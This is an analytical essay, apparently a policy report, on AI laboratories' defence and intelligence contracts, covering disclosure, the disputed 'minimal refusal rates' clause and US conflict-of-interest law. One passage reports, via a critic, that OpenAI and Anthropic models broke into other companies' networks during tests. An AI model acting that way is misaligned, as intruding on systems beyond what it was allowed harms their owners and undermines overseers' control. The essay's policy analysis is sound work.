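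None of this affects whether the accusations against China are true. Journalists and researchers documented the surveillance of Uyghurs long before OpenAI mentioned it. But readers depend on OpenAI for the proposal described in its October report, because only OpenAI holds the user's messages. OpenAI also gains from such stories, since they support its argument that democracies should lead in AI. Both facts bear on its credibility and are reasons to ask for corroboration.

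Disputes about standing can drag on without settling anything. A later paper that shares Cohen's title, *Casting the first stone*, applied his test to Cohen himself and argued that he had no standing to criticise Israel's condemnation, because his own criticism was ungrounded and driven by anger. Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*, suggests that such challenges are better used to help both sides understand the alleged wrong. Anyone who asks why OpenAI bans one government's analysts and serves another's soon has to explain what makes surveillance wrong, and whether that depends on who is being watched or on who can stop the surveillance.

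### Political authority and regulation by contract

Even a fully credible supplier with a clean record is still a private company. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that "[w]e wouldn't want Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35" and then choosing its missions. He distrusts the Trump administration and finds Anthropic's two limits reasonable, so he tests the principle on a less sympathetic supplier. In his example, xAI refuses in 2029 to let a new administration use its models for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who cheered Anthropic in 2026 would want that president to be free to drop xAI. If so, they can't base a supplier's authority on whether they like its values.

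Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" because the rules for military AI come largely from agreements between the government and individual vendors. These agreements bind only the parties that signed them. Procurement law also gives a vendor little power to stop an agency while it is breaking the rules. Under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor typically has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. Under an other transaction agreement, which lies outside most procurement rules, it has only the remedies it negotiated. Those may include termination, but the agency will already have run the disputed search by then.

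Tillipman also notes that OpenAI's published terms leave open which part of the agreement prevails if the company's safeguards block a request that "any lawful use" permits. In early 2026 the GSA, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed settling this in its own contracts with a clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse work based on the contractor's "discretionary policies".

*Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026), by a Harvard law student, uses the phrase "reverse regulation" for private firms dictating how public institutions may use a technology. Gantt agrees with Anthropic's limits but thinks Anthropic has no right to set them, because voters can't remove its directors and a new chief executive could quietly drop them. He also fears that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms without a dispute,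 there would have been no hearing or vote, and the public would have learned little about the administration's plans.

As Abiri argues, publishing its rules doesn't give a company a mandate to set them. In 2023 Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model, and their list overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. Abiri takes this as proof that public input is possible and produces different principles. The exercise covered a chatbot's general behaviour, so it can't show what the public would have said about intelligence agencies, but it does show that even a thoughtful company's values can differ from the public's.

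The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects even to the laboratories' role as advisers to the Pentagon. Its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called letting them arbitrate risks with life-or-death consequences a "subversion of democratic processes". She also doubts their competence, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Khlaaf wants independent assessment instead. Assessors would still need the laboratories' cooperation to examine unreleased models, but the laboratories need not make the final judgment.

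Civil liberties groups have long preferred statutes to company promises. The American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology all supported a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before obtaining certain personal data from brokers. Such a statute would apply whichever model an agency used, including one it had built itself. The House passed the bill in April 2024, but the Senate did not.

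That failure counts against part of Gantt's argument. It came more than a year before the Pentagon's awards to the four laboratories, so private limits in those contracts can't have caused it. Gantt cites the 1978 surveillance act, which Congress passed after a Senate committee exposed spying on Americans by the CIA and FBI. The example supports the view that scandal produces legislation, but it is weaker support for the claim that private limits prevent legislation. The dispute over Anthropic's limits also gave the subject more publicity than it had had for years.

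The laboratories' main defence is that they don't need political authority to refuse a sale. Rozenshtein accepts this. A company may sell on its own terms, the government may buy elsewhere, and neither may conscript the other. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans only withheld its own tool and did not prohibit the Pentagon from carrying out such surveillance. But while Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, Anthropic's terms worked almost like a regulation, because an agency that wanted such a model there had no alternative. With several suppliers on those networks, one company's refusal is much closer to an ordinary commercial choice.

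Their other defence is that the law is out of date. Rozenshtein, who wants Congress to decide, agrees that legislators wrote the surveillance statutes long before software could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now covers much more than it used to. The Pentagon can answer that Congress knows agencies buy data and has chosen not to forbid it, but a bill that passes one chamber and fails in the other is weak evidence of a choice. Where Congress has said nothing, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the agency's lawyers, who are unelected and work for an agency that wants the data. The argument for democratic control therefore supports legislation. Until Congress acts, it gives the Pentagon a better claim than Anthropic to decide, because the Pentagon's leaders answer to an elected president, but it doesn't make the Pentagon impartial.

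### Supplying or abstaining

Tillipman describes a staff meeting in March 2026 at which Sam Altman argued for working with the government. He hoped that OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would therefore work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". Otherwise, he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. He also told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

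Almost any supplier can argue that a worse one would take its place, so the argument needs evidence that taking part changes what agencies do. Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, have equally good models. Alder supplies an intelligence agency under a contract that bans searches of purchased data about Americans. Birch refuses to sell to military, intelligence or immigration agencies. Both ask Congress to require a warrant for such searches.

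Birch is more credible than Alder on the bill because it has no agency revenue to protect. But it still has interests at stake, since it competes with Alder, may want to impress customers who dislike spying, and depends on the government for export permission. It also knows less than Alder, whose engineers have seen what analysts ask for and where the model goes wrong. Most of what those engineers learned is secret. Alder can use it to advise officials with clearances but can tell the public very little of it, so its expertise helps public debate less than one might expect.

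No one can challenge Birch's moral standing by saying it supplied the means. Its refusal is weaker evidence of its values than it seems, since a company may also refuse because it lacks clearances or expects small profits. Under Todd's account, Alder keeps its moral standing if it takes its own ban seriously, for instance by giving up the contract when the agency breaks the ban. Neither laboratory has any political authority, and neither would be a suitable inspector of the other's customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that an outside checker should be neither paid by the organisation it checks nor answerable to it. The agency pays Alder, and Birch would gain from a finding that embarrassed Alder.

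Alder's involvement could reduce surveillance or increase it. Suppose that without Alder the agency would use a weaker model with no restrictions and run 1,000 searches of Americans' data a year. If it still wants to run 1,000 with Alder's model, and its lawyers turn down a fifth because of the ban, Alder has prevented 200. But a better model makes searching easier. If the agency now wants to run 1,500 and its lawyers again turn down a fifth, it runs 1,200, which is 200 more than without Alder. Outsiders don't know how many searches any real agency would want to run with a better model, or what share its lawyers would turn down, so neither Altman's argument nor the case for abstaining has been proved.

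Birch's refusal alone would probably change little, because the agency has other suppliers. If every leading laboratory also refused, the agencies would have to rely on older models, build their own or use models that anyone can download. Their tools would be worse for a time, which might protect some people. But when an agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers, there is no supplier to negotiate a ban, and no outside engineer sees how the agency uses the model.

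A laboratory that has supplied agencies can't regain all of its standing simply by giving up the contracts. Todd separates the moral standing to blame from a reputation as a reliable judge. He gives the example of a film critic who praises a film that everyone later considers a disaster. She can admit the mistake in a day, but readers will take much longer to trust her taste again. A laboratory that gave up its intelligence contracts out of conviction could immediately criticise surveillance without hypocrisy, provided it was frank about its past. It would still need years of consistent conduct before outsiders had good reason to believe its assurances.

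OpenAI's contract amendment of March 2026 suggests that suppliers and outsiders have different kinds of influence. Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash and finds no formal legal or governance review behind it. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Objections from people outside the negotiations led OpenAI to ask the Pentagon for stricter wording, which it could do because it had a contract.

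## What is disclosed, and what disclosure achieves

The public could object to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement in March 2026 because OpenAI had published some of the clauses. Laboratories and security agencies keep most of their agreements private, so outsiders usually have to piece the terms together from incomplete sources.

An outsider judging whether a sale has influenced a laboratory's rules on surveillance would need to know who the customer is, how much it pays and what the contract permits. It would also help to know what exceptions the laboratory has made to its usage policy, whether its staff work inside the agency, and whether it has altered the model for this customer, refused requests or found breaches. The table compares what four kinds of source have revealed about defence and intelligence contracts.

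| | Announcements | Procurement databases | Securities filings | Freedom of information releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Usually named | Named, if the contract is unclassified | Named mainly in disputes | Named |
| Value | Ceiling | Money committed so far | Only if it matters to investors | Ceiling |
| Permitted uses | Selected clauses | A line or two | General terms | Some clauses, many redacted |
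| Policy exceptions | General criteria | Nothing | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Embedded staff | OpenAI's promise of cleared engineers | Nothing | Nothing specific | A clause in OpenAI's contract |
| Altered models | That government versions exist | Nothing | Nothing specific | A disputed clause |
| Refusals and breaches | Anthropic's refusal of terms | Nothing | Disputes that threaten revenue | Nothing specific |

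Agencies' AI inventories could be a fifth source, but the April 2025 White House memorandum that governs them exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, and national security systems at other agencies. The inventories are therefore of some use for examining immigration enforcement, but not the NSA.

### What companies and officials announce

Companies choose what to emphasise in their disclosures. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon award in June 2025, it mentioned "proactive cyber defense" and improvements to administration, including health care for service members and their families. The Pentagon's notice of the same contract described prototypes for national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions can be accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's post would not have learned that the work included warfighting.

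Announcements can also mislead about dates. Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy in June 2024, and in November it announced that it would supply agencies through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. But in its response to Hegseth's designation, Anthropic wrote that it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024". If that support included paid work, the company made its first sale at about the time it changed its rules, roughly five months before it announced the partnership.

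Officials don't disclose information any more systematically. After the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements in May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) could not tell which products they covered, since NVIDIA, for example, releases language models as well as making chips. The public learned that ChatGPT and Grok had replaced Claude in the Maven targeting system because Emil Michael mentioned it to a small group of reporters at a conference, as Vincent recounted.

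Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks some of this reticence is unnecessary. He told DefenseScoop that a defence official should have been more forthcoming about how the Pentagon would work with the four laboratories on testing their models. He said that when he ran the Center, he avoided anything sensitive but felt he owed people an account of testing.

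### The Cyber Command contract

USAspending, the best-known federal procurement database, leaves out other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that the Pentagon favours for AI. Anyone could once search for these agreements in an older database, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting that site to SAM.gov, where readers need an account to see them.

The journalist Jack Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, had awarded OpenAI $3.5 million. This was OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payout from the federal government, but Poulson found only one discussion of the contract that appeared to be written by a person, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis firm. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*, a commercial copy of the official record,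 lists the purpose as "AI platform training" and the term as 16 October 2025 to 15 October 2026.

The contract was therefore running on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict that statement. But Cyber Command and the NSA work closely together, and one officer has traditionally led both. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led both, now sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI did not answer when Poulson asked whether it had taken steps to deal with that connection. Anyone weighing OpenAI's assurance about the NSA would have wanted to know about the contract and what "AI platform training" meant, since it could be a course in drafting memos or something much closer to cyber operations.

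The databases are more useful on money. OpenAI's main Pentagon award is widely described as worth $200 million. According to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 when it signed, about 1 per cent of that. By the end of March 2026 it had added one dollar, although the two sides had by then agreed to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. The classified work may have been cheap at first, or the Pentagon may have paid for it in ways that this record does not cover. The committed sum is better evidence of what OpenAI had received than the $200 million ceiling, which shows what it could hope for.

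The amount an agency pays can also understate its relationship with a supplier. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announces a deal with the General Services Administration that waives the licence fee for governments, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price they pay for usage. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year in licence fees. A record of spending would not show this discount, so a reader might take the low figure as a sign that the company had little at stake.

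The databases also contain errors. The Pentagon's notice placed most of the prototype work around Washington, but the database lists Las Vegas. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, exploited a flaw to insert two fake subcontracts to OpenAI, each worth $1, into official records. He told Poulson that he had reported his findings to a government inspector general in mid-2025, but the entries were still there when Poulson wrote. The fake entries cast little doubt on the Cyber Command contract, because that record came from the command's own procurement office.

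### What investors learn

Securities filings have an advantage over blog posts because investors can sue a company for misleading them. According to Nolan, about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus are risk warnings. The company warns that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the president's order and the Pentagon's designation, and that selling to agencies carries the further risk that the government's view of the company will change (Business Standard, relaying Reuters). A reader learns more about the pressure on a supplier from these warnings than from any laboratory's usage policy.

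The law requires companies to tell investors what matters to them as investors. Even the full $200 million is a tiny share of Anthropic's sales, and a company of that size has no obvious duty to list a $3.5 million contract, even if it might interest people worried about surveillance. Nor does it have an obvious duty to disclose an exception to its usage policy, which may bring in no money.

The other suppliers' filings have different gaps. Alphabet, which owns Google, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, report to investors, but both are so large that a contract to supply AI models to an intelligence agency could be included in a larger total and not shown separately. OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and said that a share sale "may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

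Investors and business partners sometimes disclose information about a laboratory that the laboratory itself does not. Between January and mid-July 2026, before Anthropic had published any filing of its own, 999 filings by other companies mentioned it (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Such filings are a good source on who owns shares in a laboratory and who rents computers to it, but a business partner has much less reason to report how the Pentagon uses Claude.

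### The contract papers released in September 2026

Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified material and confidential business information. A separate law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. Agencies generally have to give a supplier a chance to object before releasing its business information, so a laboratory can influence what the public learns about its own contracts.

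Obtaining government records is also slow, and the records may be heavily redacted. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in April 2024 for records on how the NSA uses AI and how this affects Americans' rights (ACLU, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2024). The parties were still working through the request in June 2025, according to *Parties*, a report by the legal news service Mealey's. Democracy Forward, a legal group, began asking in March 2025 for documents on the government's use of AI, including to monitor foreign students who protest, and sued after receiving nothing. The Air Force replied to a request about a generative AI test but blacked out whole pages (404 Media, *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*).

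In 2026 The Intercept obtained an unusually large release by suing alongside Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group. The release contained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including later amendments. The group posted the papers on its website, so readers can check Biddle's reporting for The Intercept against them. The government redacted many of the pages heavily. The only classified-network contract it released was OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents when Biddle's article appeared on 8 September.

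The papers describe a much closer relationship than the sale of a software licence. All four agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for measuring how well a model does military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on what their models can do and where the technology is heading. Google was also to brief it on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified settings.

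Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, talking through an invented crisis and deciding what they would do. The Pentagon hoped that these exercises, along with the companies' briefings and risk forecasts, would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

These activities have ordinary justifications. The military needs to understand a model to use it well, and the developer needs to understand the military's work to build the right thing. But the activities also give suppliers influence and inside knowledge. A laboratory that has seen the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI knows what to build for its next bid, and one that forecasts risks can direct attention to some dangers and away from others. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that the laboratories'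 forecasts had so far offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. A supplier that emphasises an arms race is also making a case for buying more AI, though this does not make the forecast wrong.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thought the papers cast "some doubt" on the contractual limits that the companies say they want. She pointed out that the laboratories announced red lines long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The papers show the close collaboration more clearly than they support doubt about the limits, because an autonomous system may be a supply drone or a program that files reports, and because Anthropic was working under these same agreements when it gave up its military business over two limits.

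Outsiders cannot answer most of their questions from the papers. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested document is P00003, an update to OpenAI's 2025 agreement that called for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording.

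The Intercept had reason to think it held the final text, because it had asked only for signed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, recorded OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

The government's lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and that the document might be a draft. He promised a full explanation but stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. In its last statement, the Pentagon said that no "active" contract with OpenAI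 contains the phrase.

OpenAI's account is plausible. The signature of 6 February shows that the company agreed to some version of P00003, which could have been a later one without the phrase. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file. The Pentagon's final statement is narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it never agreed to such language, while the Pentagon's use of the word "active" allows for an earlier contract that contained the phrase. Either could have settled the matter by producing the signed page, but neither gave it to The Intercept.

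Anthropic, like OpenAI, has offered models with looser refusals, advertising in June 2025 that its government models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Some loosening is necessary, because an analyst can hardly use a model that declines to read a secret document. But the public needs to know which refusals a company removed, and neither Anthropic's sentence nor the disputed clause specifies them.

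### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

Even complete disclosure might not have the effect its supporters expect. The best-known evidence is from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005), in which students guessed the value of the coins in a series of jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, they received a suggestion from an adviser, another student who had examined the jar up close and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

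The experimenters varied how they paid the advisers and whether the guessers knew about it. The averages were roughly as follows:

| Adviser's pay | Did the guesser know? | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| More for accurate guesses | Yes | $16.50 | $14 |
| More for high guesses | No | $20 | $17 |
| More for high guesses | Yes | $24 | $18 |

Advisers who stood to gain from high guesses suggested higher figures, and added about another $4 when the guessers had been told of this incentive. Those guessers became more sceptical, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who had not been told, and their advisers earned more.

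Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate it to compensate. Disclosure may also act as a moral licence, so that advisers who have warned listeners about a conflict of interest feel less obliged to give fair advice.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries, to their own benefit. People who learned of the conflict trusted the advice less but followed it more often, partly because rejecting it would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. This pressure weakened when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

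In the coin experiment, advisers had no way to give up their incentive. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. When advisers knew that the conflict would be disclosed, more of them turned it down, and their advice improved. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure helped when listeners could pay to punish a misleading adviser. Disclosure therefore seems to work mainly by changing what advisers do, and only when they can avoid the conflict or have something to lose. It does much less to help listeners correct for bias by themselves.

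### From advisers to companies with secret contracts

The disclosure experiments were small and mostly involved one person advising another for modest sums, so they are a rough guide to how a company behaves. Moral licence is felt by individuals, whereas a usage policy is written by many people, so this effect carries over to a company less easily than the incentive to exaggerate. A laboratory that knows readers distrust its promises about the Pentagon may word those promises more firmly without making the contract stricter.

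The social pressure that Sah and colleagues found probably has little effect on someone who reads a policy at home, but it could affect an official who meets a laboratory's engineers every week and would have to tell them that their risk forecast looks self-serving.

Correcting for bias is also harder for the public than it was for the students, who knew that their advisers wanted high numbers. A reader of a surveillance rule can't be sure which way the rule is biased or how much money is involved. Learning that a laboratory sells to the Pentagon makes that reader more suspicious but doesn't show them how to correct for any bias.

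The finding about avoidable conflicts is more promising. All four laboratories have already announced that they sell to the Pentagon, so disclosing it again would hardly change their behaviour. A duty to publish each exception to a usage policy might change it, because a company would have to consider how the exception would look before granting it. Disclosing a laboratory's dependence on export permission would have no such effect, because no supplier can give up that dependence.

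Publishing the terms themselves is even more useful. In the coin experiment, the adviser's pay mattered only because the guessers could not see the jars well enough to count the coins. Lawyers and journalists could examine the wording of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in February 2026. The previous year's announcement of a $200 million ceiling had included no comparable wording.

The need for secrecy limits what laboratories can disclose. An adversary could learn from a published list of refused requests what an agency had tried to do, and an agency may have good reason to hide which model it uses for a particular operation. Those concerns apply much less to the wording of a surveillance limit, which OpenAI has published in part, and they do not rule out publishing totals. US intelligence agencies have for years published an annual count of the foreigners they target under Section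 702 without naming them. A laboratory could similarly publish how many exceptions it has granted to security agencies and how many it has refused. It could also publish the number of breaches it has found, but on a classified network a count of zero might mean only that the laboratory could not check for them.

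## Conflict-of-interest rules for contractors, officials and directors

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. US law sometimes requires more than disclosure and bars a company from a contract or an official from a decision. Separate rules apply to companies that sell to the government and to people who work for it.

### The three classes of organisational conflict

An organisational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other interests or roles may bias its work for an agency or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) makes contracting officers, who sign contracts for an agency, responsible for finding and resolving such conflicts. FAR's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) implements a 1988 defence spending law. In 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which lists three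 classes of conflict: unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposed rule to implement that act, defines each class.

Suppose the Pentagon pays a laboratory to write a test of how well models summarise intercepted messages, and to forecast the risks of the next generation of models. The Pentagon then uses both to choose a supplier, and the laboratory bids. This example is hypothetical, but the July 2025 agreements already provide for risk forecasts.

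The laboratory would have unequal access to information if the Pentagon had shown it sample messages, or plans for buying AI, that other bidders never saw. Experience from earlier government work, which the proposed rule calls a "natural advantage", does not count by itself. Under the rule, officers are to look for hard facts rather than rely on suspicion. All four laboratories can receive similar briefings under the 2025 agreements, so none may have much advantage over the other three, but a newcomer such as Reflection would have a stronger complaint.

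The ground rules are biased if the laboratory has materially influenced the requirements or scoring for another contract. For example, a test that counts every refusal as a mistake favours a model that rarely refuses. The proposed rule also addresses companies that skew a competition by accident. According to Kanzawa and Irvine's *Organizational Conflicts of Interest at the Federal, State, and Local Levels*, a bidder can even acquire this conflict by hiring someone who worked on the specifications.

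Impaired objectivity concerns the quality of the advice. If the laboratory's researchers find that its next model often attributes messages to the wrong person, the company could lose the sale by saying so in its forecast. The laboratory would have the same problem if it scored its own model against a rival's. The FAR has long required safeguards before a contractor may evaluate its own offers or a competitor's.

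Two exceptions in the FAR's rule on specifications weaken the case against the laboratories. A company may supply specifications for its own product at the government's request, and companies representing their industry may help draft requirements under government supervision. The Pentagon could describe much of the laboratories' advice in one of these ways.

The second exception makes sense only if officials understand the product well enough to supervise. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check military AI, since many of the systems are proprietary. They also report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide testing of major weapons systems. As a result, officials will probably rely more on suppliers' own tests and forecasts.

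### Remedies and firewalls

Officers can avoid, neutralise or mitigate a conflict, and under FAR's *9.505 General rules* (2026) they should judge each contract on its own facts. The Pentagon could avoid the conflict over the test by asking a university to write it, or by taking advice from several companies instead of one. It could neutralise the conflict by letting the laboratory write the test but barring it from the resulting competition. Such a bar would exclude one of the handful of companies that make frontier models. Most laboratories would presumably turn down the test-writing work to keep their chance of winning the larger contract.

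Mitigation lets the company keep both roles under certain conditions. The usual condition for unequal access is a firewall, meaning procedures and access controls that stop staff who have seen the government's information from passing it to colleagues who prepare bids. In the example, researchers who had seen the sample messages could not help with the bid or use the messages to train the competing model. This restriction would defeat one of the Pentagon's reasons for sharing data with the laboratories, which is to help them improve their models for military work.

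A firewall does little about biased ground rules or impaired objectivity. It separates some employees from others, but the whole company profits if a test favours its model or a forecast plays down a danger.

The 2025 proposal would also let an officer accept the risk of impaired objectivity if the risk is manageable and the expected benefit outweighs it. Senior officials can waive the requirements altogether under both the current rules and the proposal. The current FAR requires the officer to put the waiver request and the decision in the contract file, which the public does not normally see. An agency could therefore follow the rules without outsiders knowing that anyone had found a conflict.

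### Which deals the rules reach

The FAR's conflict rules do not govern the laboratories' best-known Pentagon contracts. Poulson identifies the 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic as other transaction agreements, which the FAR does not cover. He does not name Google's and xAI's awards, but they came from the same office and contain similar provisions, so they are probably the same type of agreement. OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command is also of this type.

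Some safeguards still apply despite the exemption. Congress applied the Procurement Integrity Act to the Pentagon's prototype agreements, so officials may not leak one bidder's confidential information to another. The parties can also add a conflict-of-interest clause to an agreement. The papers released in September 2026 are too heavily redacted to show whether the laboratories' agreements contain one.

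One argument for keeping these agreements free of the FAR is that contracting rules can deter AI companies. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. Bowne ranks the Pentagon's contracting rules among the largest obstacles to working with it and recommends broader authority for other transactions. A short conflict clause would probably not drive many companies away, however, because the decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite those rules.

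The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets conflict-of-interest rules for the purchases it covers, including many made through the General Services Administration. Regulators have been trying to update these rules since 2011. They withdrew their first proposal in 2021 and issued a second in January 2025, just before President Trump took office. The September 2025 regulatory agenda, published on GovInfo, still listed it as unfinished.

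By then the administration had begun rewriting the entire FAR to remove anything that was neither required by statute nor essential to sound purchasing. The rewritten Part 3, on business ethics, left out the 2025 proposal, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* reports that the regulators said they would deal with it in a separate rulemaking.

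The older conflict rules have so far survived the rewriting of the federal procurement regulations. In *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026), DoD told its contracting officers to use a revised Part 9 from 17 February. The revised text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps Subpart 9.5 and its headings on specifications, evaluation services and proprietary information. In September 2026 the regulators proposed permanent versions of Part 9 and 15 other parts. They took comments until 19 October but gave no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

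The table compares the existing rules with the 2025 proposal for four kinds of purchase.

| Purchase | Existing conflict rules | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype under an other transaction agreement | Do not apply | Would not apply |
| Model bought as a commercial product | Apply | Exempt |
| Testing or advice bought as a commercial service | Apply | Would apply above a minimum value |
| Model supplied to a contractor, which sells the finished system | Officer can consider the supplier's interests | New clauses would not bind the supplier if the model is a commercial product or service |

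The regulators chose to cover commercial services because many conflicts arise when the government buys advice. But a laboratory might sell the same model either as licensed software or as a service run on its own computers, so whether the new clauses applied could depend on how the sale was labelled.

A low price could also exempt a sale from the proposed rules. The proposal generally exempts purchases below the "simplified acquisition threshold", which has been $350,000 since October 2025. At the promotional price of $1 per user, an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $10,000 for Claude. The agency might then come to depend on Claude and buy much more of it. The regulators asked for comments on whether to cover small contracts that lead to larger ones.

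### Officials' financial interests

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, the main criminal statute on officials' conflicts, forbids executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. The ban also applies when the matter would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or any organisation with which the official is negotiating a job. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The statute does not cover the president, the vice-president or members of Congress.

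An official who helps negotiate Google's agreement for classified networks might own shares in its parent company, Alphabet. An exemption for small holdings in listed companies, long set at $15,000, would let an official with $14,000 of shares take part. An official with $16,000 would have to sell some shares, stay out of the negotiation or obtain a waiver, even though the agreement could hardly affect Alphabet's share price. The exemption would not cover shares in a private company such as OpenAI, however small the holding.

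A contract is a "particular matter", and so is a rule aimed at one industry, but a policy that affects many different groups usually is not. Section 208 also covers only financial interests. It did not forbid Emil Michael from both negotiating with Anthropic and assessing it as a security risk, because the overlap between those two jobs was not a financial interest.

Section 208 also applies to special government employees, whom the government expects to serve for no more than 130 days in a year. The category lets agencies use experts who keep their private jobs, and holding this status is not evidence of wrongdoing. Kevin Rhodes, who led the rewrite of the FAR, has stayed on to help finish it, apparently as a special government employee. Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) describes the role as limited.

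An agency can waive section 208 in writing if it decides that an official's financial interest is too small to affect the integrity of their work. It can also grant a waiver to a special government employee on an advisory committee if it decides that the need for their expertise outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

David Sacks received waivers in 2025, when he was a special government employee and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. White House lawyers wrote that he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in both fields, and that the remainder was not substantial enough to affect his service. Sacks's spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. His job was to advise on policy rather than buy models for agencies, but the waivers show how the law can let someone work on policy for an industry in which they have investments.

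Part 3 of the FAR has separate rules for contractors' employees who help an agency with its purchasing. The regulators proposed to revise these rules in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process*. An employer must forbid covered employees to use non-public information for personal gain and must have them sign non-disclosure agreements. A laboratory's engineer who scored bids under a FAR contract could be covered, but one who showed intelligence analysts how to search location records would not be.

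### Ties between laboratories and national security officials

Section 207 of the same title limits what officials may do for a new employer after they leave government. They may never represent anyone before the government on a specific contract or case in which they took a substantial personal part. The same ban applies for two years to specific matters they were responsible for in their last year of service. For a year, senior officials also may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf. A 2017 law bars retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Pentagon for two years.

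Paul Nakasone led the NSA and Cyber Command until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. He said at the time that OpenAI's mission fitted his values and his experience in public service. He could legally take the seat without a waiver, and section 208 no longer applied to him after he left the government.

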